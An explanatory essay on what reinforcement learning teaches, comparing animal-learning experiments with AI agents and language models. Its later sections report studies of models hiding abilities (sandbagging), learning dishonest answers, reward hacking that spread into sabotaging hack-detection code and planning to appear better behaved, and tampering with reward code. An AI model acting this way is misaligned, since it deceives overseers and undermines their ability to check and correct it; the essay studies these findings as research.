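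These results complicate a more recent claim about new abilities. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model needed many attempts to solve or failed to solve in 256. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

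Cai and colleagues interpret this as expanding what the models can do. But about 60 worked solutions is very little to learn from, and Greenblatt and colleagues had shown that even fewer can bring out an ability a model already has. The gain at 256 attempts does not rule out that explanation, because a password-locked model might also fail 256 times in a row. The experiment does show that adding a few worked solutions produced a gain that training on reward alone did not.

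In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities by a method that resists elicitation better than a password does. On a code-writing task, prompting failed to reveal the hidden ability and only further training did. Also in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the performance of models that were deliberately underperforming. It sometimes improved ordinary models as well, so a sharp rise in performance after a little training does not prove that a model was hiding an ability.

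Reinforcement learning can also hide what a model knows. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave models logic puzzles in which a conclusion might or might not follow from given facts and rules. The answer "it follows" earned a small reward even without a proof, while "it does not follow" earned a larger one, but only with a complete list of what did follow. When the small, certain reward clearly exceeded the larger one multiplied by the model's chance of getting the list right, most of the models learned to answer "it follows" almost every time.

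Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier that separated the two kinds of puzzle using the model's internal activity. They applied the same classifier to ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer. Given one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. As with the mice, this does not prove that the models use the information. But from their answers alone, the models would have seemed no longer able to tell the puzzles apart.

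## What reinforced behaviour carries over to new situations

Two agents with the same learning curve can have learned different things. Suppose two programs reach the exit of the two-junction maze on every run. One has learned to turn right and then left, and the other has learned to turn towards a lamp above the exit. Their scores are identical until somebody moves the exit and the lamp. The second program then follows the lamp to the new exit, while the first makes its old turns and ends up in a dead end. To find out which kind of agent they have, experimenters must change the situation or the value of the reward.

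### How an update spreads

In the small-step account, learning carries over to a new situation to the extent that the learner represents it like the old one. The simplest version describes each situation by a list of numbers, called features. The learner multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, such as its tendency to peck:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Take one situation with features (1, 0) and another with features (0.8, 0.6), and start both weights at 0. A reward in the first situation raises the score there by 0.5. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so w₁ rises to 0.5 and w₂ stays at 0. The score in the second situation is now 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although the learner has never been there. In a situation with features (0, 1), the score is still 0. In general,

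change in the new situation = change in the old one × (x·x′) / (x·x)

where x·x′ is the sum of the products of matching features.

This spread can also make it harder to learn different responses to the two situations. If the second situation never brings food, the learner has to lower its score there from 0.4 to 0. A single correction that does this changes the weights to 0.18 and −0.24, which also cuts the score in the first situation from 0.5 to 0.18. The learner needs several rounds of practice in both situations before it can respond strongly in the first and not at all in the second.

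A neural network follows the same formula for very small updates, but its features are the rates at which its output changes with each weight. These rates shift during training, so the network can start to distinguish two situations that it once treated alike.

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured this kind of spread in pigeons in 1956. They gave birds food for pecking at a disc lit in one colour, such as yellowish green (550 nanometres), then showed them other colours without giving them food. The birds pecked at those too, but more slowly the further the wavelength was from the original, according to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958). A linear learner would do the same if nearby wavelengths shared most of their features.

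Guttman and Kalish had also expected pecking to fall off faster in parts of the spectrum where pigeons distinguish colours easily, but they found little sign of this. A bird may see that a colour is new and peck anyway, in case it brings food. Honig and Urcuioli (1981), in *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*, reviewed 25 years of research on this and related problems. Similarity between situations can explain why behaviour carries over only if researchers can establish independently which situations are alike for the learner. If they infer the similarity from the pecking, using it to explain the pecking is circular.

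### What a rat knows about its lever

Thorndike's theory predicts that a response can spread to similar situations, but not that it will depend on the reward's later value, because the bond he proposed between situation and response contains no record of the reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, using a method now called *outcome devaluation*.

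1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill after eating.
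3. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general feeling of sickness cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because it led to nothing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought the pellets, and that the pellets were now bad.

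A model-based agent could do the same, but a Q-learning agent would have to press again and experience the result.

Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, or to do these in the opposite order. They then injected some rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after a session with sucrose. They injected the others six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness also performed the first action less often.

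A rat may know what food its actions bring before it learns, by tasting the food again, that it no longer likes it. But Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed levers and pulled chains less even when they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that differences in apparatus explain the disagreement. In many of their own earlier experiments, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, which put the lever press one step further from the reward.

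### Does practice make habits?

Adams had also found the opposite result in a 1980 experiment, described in Nelson's (2006) *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed the lever as often as controls when it produced nothing. When pressing brought sucrose again, they pressed less than the controls, so they did have the aversion. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with the aversion pressed less if they had earlier made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. Psychologists concluded that an action starts out goal-directed and with practice becomes a *habit* that the situation triggers whatever the outcome is worth.

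On this view, Thorndike was right about well-practised actions and Tolman about new ones. But even in rats, practice does not always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that extensively trained rats still responded to devaluation. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training when rats had to make a certain number of presses for each reward. Nelson found that habits developed as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and that changing the schedule or size of the reward made overtrained rats sensitive to its value again.

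Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in people in 2009. Volunteers who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those with one day of training pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either two or 33 practice trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students no more shocks would come there. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

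Two other experiments repeated Tricomi's design. The table gives the results of the second, in which people could eat as much as they liked of either popcorn or M&Ms before the test.

| Training | Average presses during training | Change in presses per second, other snack | Change in presses per second, snack they had filled up on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

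People's press rates for the two snacks differed by 1.41 presses a second after one day of training and 1.39 after three, so more than five times as much practice did not change how well they adjusted. Two other research groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, one of them using a brain scanner, as the original study did. Both noticed that many people in both training groups had not adjusted, and suggested that the task creates habits within a day.

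In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that people who are full may still want to earn popcorn for later, or may press out of boredom. The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money so that one of the two outcomes changed from a gain to a loss. Extra training again had no effect, but this time most people adjusted. Those who kept pressing had often misunderstood the instructions. In the data from the two earlier groups, too, people were more likely to keep pressing if a snack's appeal had fallen less after they filled up on it.

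This weakens the evidence for habits after one day, but it does not show that practice never creates habits. de Wit and colleagues point out that healthy people may form habits and easily override them when they have time to think. In some experiments, people respond habitually when they have to answer very quickly and correctly when they have longer. The habit would then be another case of acquisition without expression. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training did produce habits in people who played a phone game in daily life. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found none in three preregistered experiments with a different test, which changes whether the action still brings the reward.

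A simulated agent shows the expected pattern more clearly. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, an agent learned to leave by the left exit, and then its goal moved to the right exit. The longer it had practised, the more it kept going left. This shows that the theory can work in a program, but it doesn't show that people's brains work the same way.

### Skilled agents with the wrong target

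Unlike devaluation, which changes the reward, the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) changed the situation. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

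In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. An agent that is simply incompetent does nothing sensible. One way to distinguish the two more exactly is to compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some target with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed policy with no target.

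In a small grid world, one agent went to the old location of its goal. The negative logarithm of the probability of its path was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second. A lower number means a more probable path, so the first explanation fits far better. For an agent that got stuck when it started somewhere new, the numbers were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the second explanation.

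The linear learner described earlier shows how an agent can learn the wrong target. Suppose it has one feature for the coin and one for the wall at the end of the level. During training, the two always appear together and are followed by a reward of 1. The coin feature has a value of 1 and the wall feature a value of 3, because the wall takes up more of the screen. The weights grow in the same proportion as the features and settle at 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall, which predict the reward perfectly (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1). In a new level, the learner predicts a reward of 0.9 for the wall alone and 0.1 for the coin alone. More training of the same kind will not change these predictions, because no prediction error is left.

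Levels that separate the coin from the wall produce prediction errors. A coin in the middle of a level scores 0.1 but brings a reward of 1, so the coin's weight rises. A wall without a coin scores 0.9 but brings no reward, so the wall's weight falls. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere.

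Including exceptions in training did not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, where it was always in the upper right corner. When they varied its position within a small region around that corner, the agents still tended to head for the corner. They stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large. The linear learner would eventually have corrected its weights in either case, so it is at best a partial account of what these networks do.

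The CoinRun agent was trained with PPO, whose second network, called the critic, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. In another experiment, the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving to the right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

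*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a different algorithm, ACE, solved the problem. The agent kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and came to pursue the coin. The original test was different because Langosco's agents could not learn from the new levels.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

An agent that always goes right could be following a very simple rule. Sokoban requires more. The player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays the game well after model-free training. It also solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps first, which gives its network more time to compute. This looks like planning, but a large set of rules of thumb might produce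 the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They used eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets.

1. They gave every square two labels. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.
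2. They trained simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, to predict each label from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board.
3. They read off the predicted labels for whole boards. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and some changed course when the first route turned out to be blocked.

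When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with the extra computation, as if the agent were improving a plan. Bush and colleagues also altered the plans to check whether the network used this information.

A probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible label. As in the linear learner, it multiplies these by the network's numbers for a square, g, and adds up the results to get the label's score. Adding w to g therefore raises that score by w·w, which is always positive. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size instead.

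| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, probably because any strong disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. But the probe weights did much better, which is good evidence that the agent acts on these plans. The plans also became readable around the point in training when the agent began to benefit from standing still.

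The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from examples of planned paths changing. The network also suits the task unusually well, because it keeps separate numbers for each square and repeats its calculation before every move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

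Their result shows that "model-free" describes how an agent learns and does not limit what it can learn to compute. Ordinary small updates gave this agent a policy that looks ahead. In some examples, the agent also adapted its plans to boards unlike those in training, with extra boxes or walls that appeared and disappeared.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Much of the debate about generalisation in language models is over whether they should learn from rewards for their own answers or by imitating worked solutions. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that models tend to memorise when they learn by imitation and generalise when they learn by reinforcement. In one of their tasks, a Llama model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model learned to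 navigate a city with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows how often models succeeded under the new rules in the text versions of these tasks.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The model trained by imitation kept following the old rules even though its instructions described the new ones. But reinforcement learning also depended on imitation here, because the starting model could not produce answers in the required form until it had imitated some solutions.

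Later in 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues argued that most of the failure came from using the same instructions throughout training. If a king counts as 10 in every set of instructions, a model can ignore that rule and still get every answer right, much as the CoinRun agent could ignore the coin. When the researchers varied the instructions, models that learned by imitation could follow new ones. When the examples also included worked reasoning, these models matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban.

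Reinforcement learning may still disturb a model's other abilities less than imitation does. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that it caused less forgetting for the same gain on a new task. A model that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to what it already does, while imitation can pull it towards answers it would rarely write. The researchers then built a set of examples that solved the task while staying as close as possible to the original model. Imitating these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The results in both disputes suggest that the choice of examples matters more than whether the model learns from a reward.

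### Cheating that spreads

Bad behaviour can carry over to new situations, just as skills can. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that every test had passed.

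The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some ways on longer tasks with tools.

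Telling the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the spread. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that breaking rules is associated with other kinds of wrongdoing in text written by people, so rewarding a trick strengthens those other kinds only when the trick is forbidden. In terms of the linear learner, the instruction changed which situations were similar.

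Imitation can have the same effect. Jan Betley and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user gave hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

Anthropic designed its experiment to make cheating likely, using tasks that the researchers knew were easy to cheat on and documents that explained how. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training. The comparison between the two instructions is stronger evidence, because the models behaved very differently in other situations even though the training tasks and rewards were the same.

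### Does an agent want its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we should not assume an agent trained to get reward wants reward. He starts from the fact that, in a policy gradient, the reward determines how far the weights move. The agent usually does not observe the reward, and the policy runs without it once training ends.

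Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it has no motive to unless training has already strengthened computations that aim at the button. Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent's goals without necessarily becoming one of them, and that researchers have to find out which goals a given training process produces.

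The CoinRun agent fits this argument, since thousands of rewards for reaching coins taught it to move right. Adams and Dickinson's rats are not a counterexample, although they did press the lever for the sake of food. A rat can see, taste and remember food, whereas the reward in a policy gradient is a number inside the training program.

Turner's argument applies less well to agents that choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves with high predicted returns. But such an agent still pursues whatever its predictor rates highly, and those predictions may be wrong. The CoinRun critic learned from the true rewards and still gave high values to a wall.

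The main reply is that long and varied training may favour policies that pursue the score itself. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a capable model may come to understand how people train and score it. A policy that does whatever scores highest will then beat an honest one wherever the scoring contains mistakes, so training will tend to favour it. On this view, the CoinRun agent headed right only because its training never penalised it for doing so. More varied training would remove such simple substitutes for pursuing the score.

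Training can favour a policy only if the agent sometimes tries it, as Turner's example of the button suggests. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model sometimes changed the code, in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. This shows that learning to cheat can lead as far as tampering with the reward. Either side can explain the result, because the model may have been pursuing reward or may have applied a habit of cheating to one more task.

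Outcome devaluation could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach a model to cheat for a high score, then tell it that the score no longer counts while leaving the trick available. The model should stop if it was cheating to get the score and continue if it was cheating out of habit. But the test would work only if the model accepted that the score no longer counted, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a misunderstood instruction can look like a habit.
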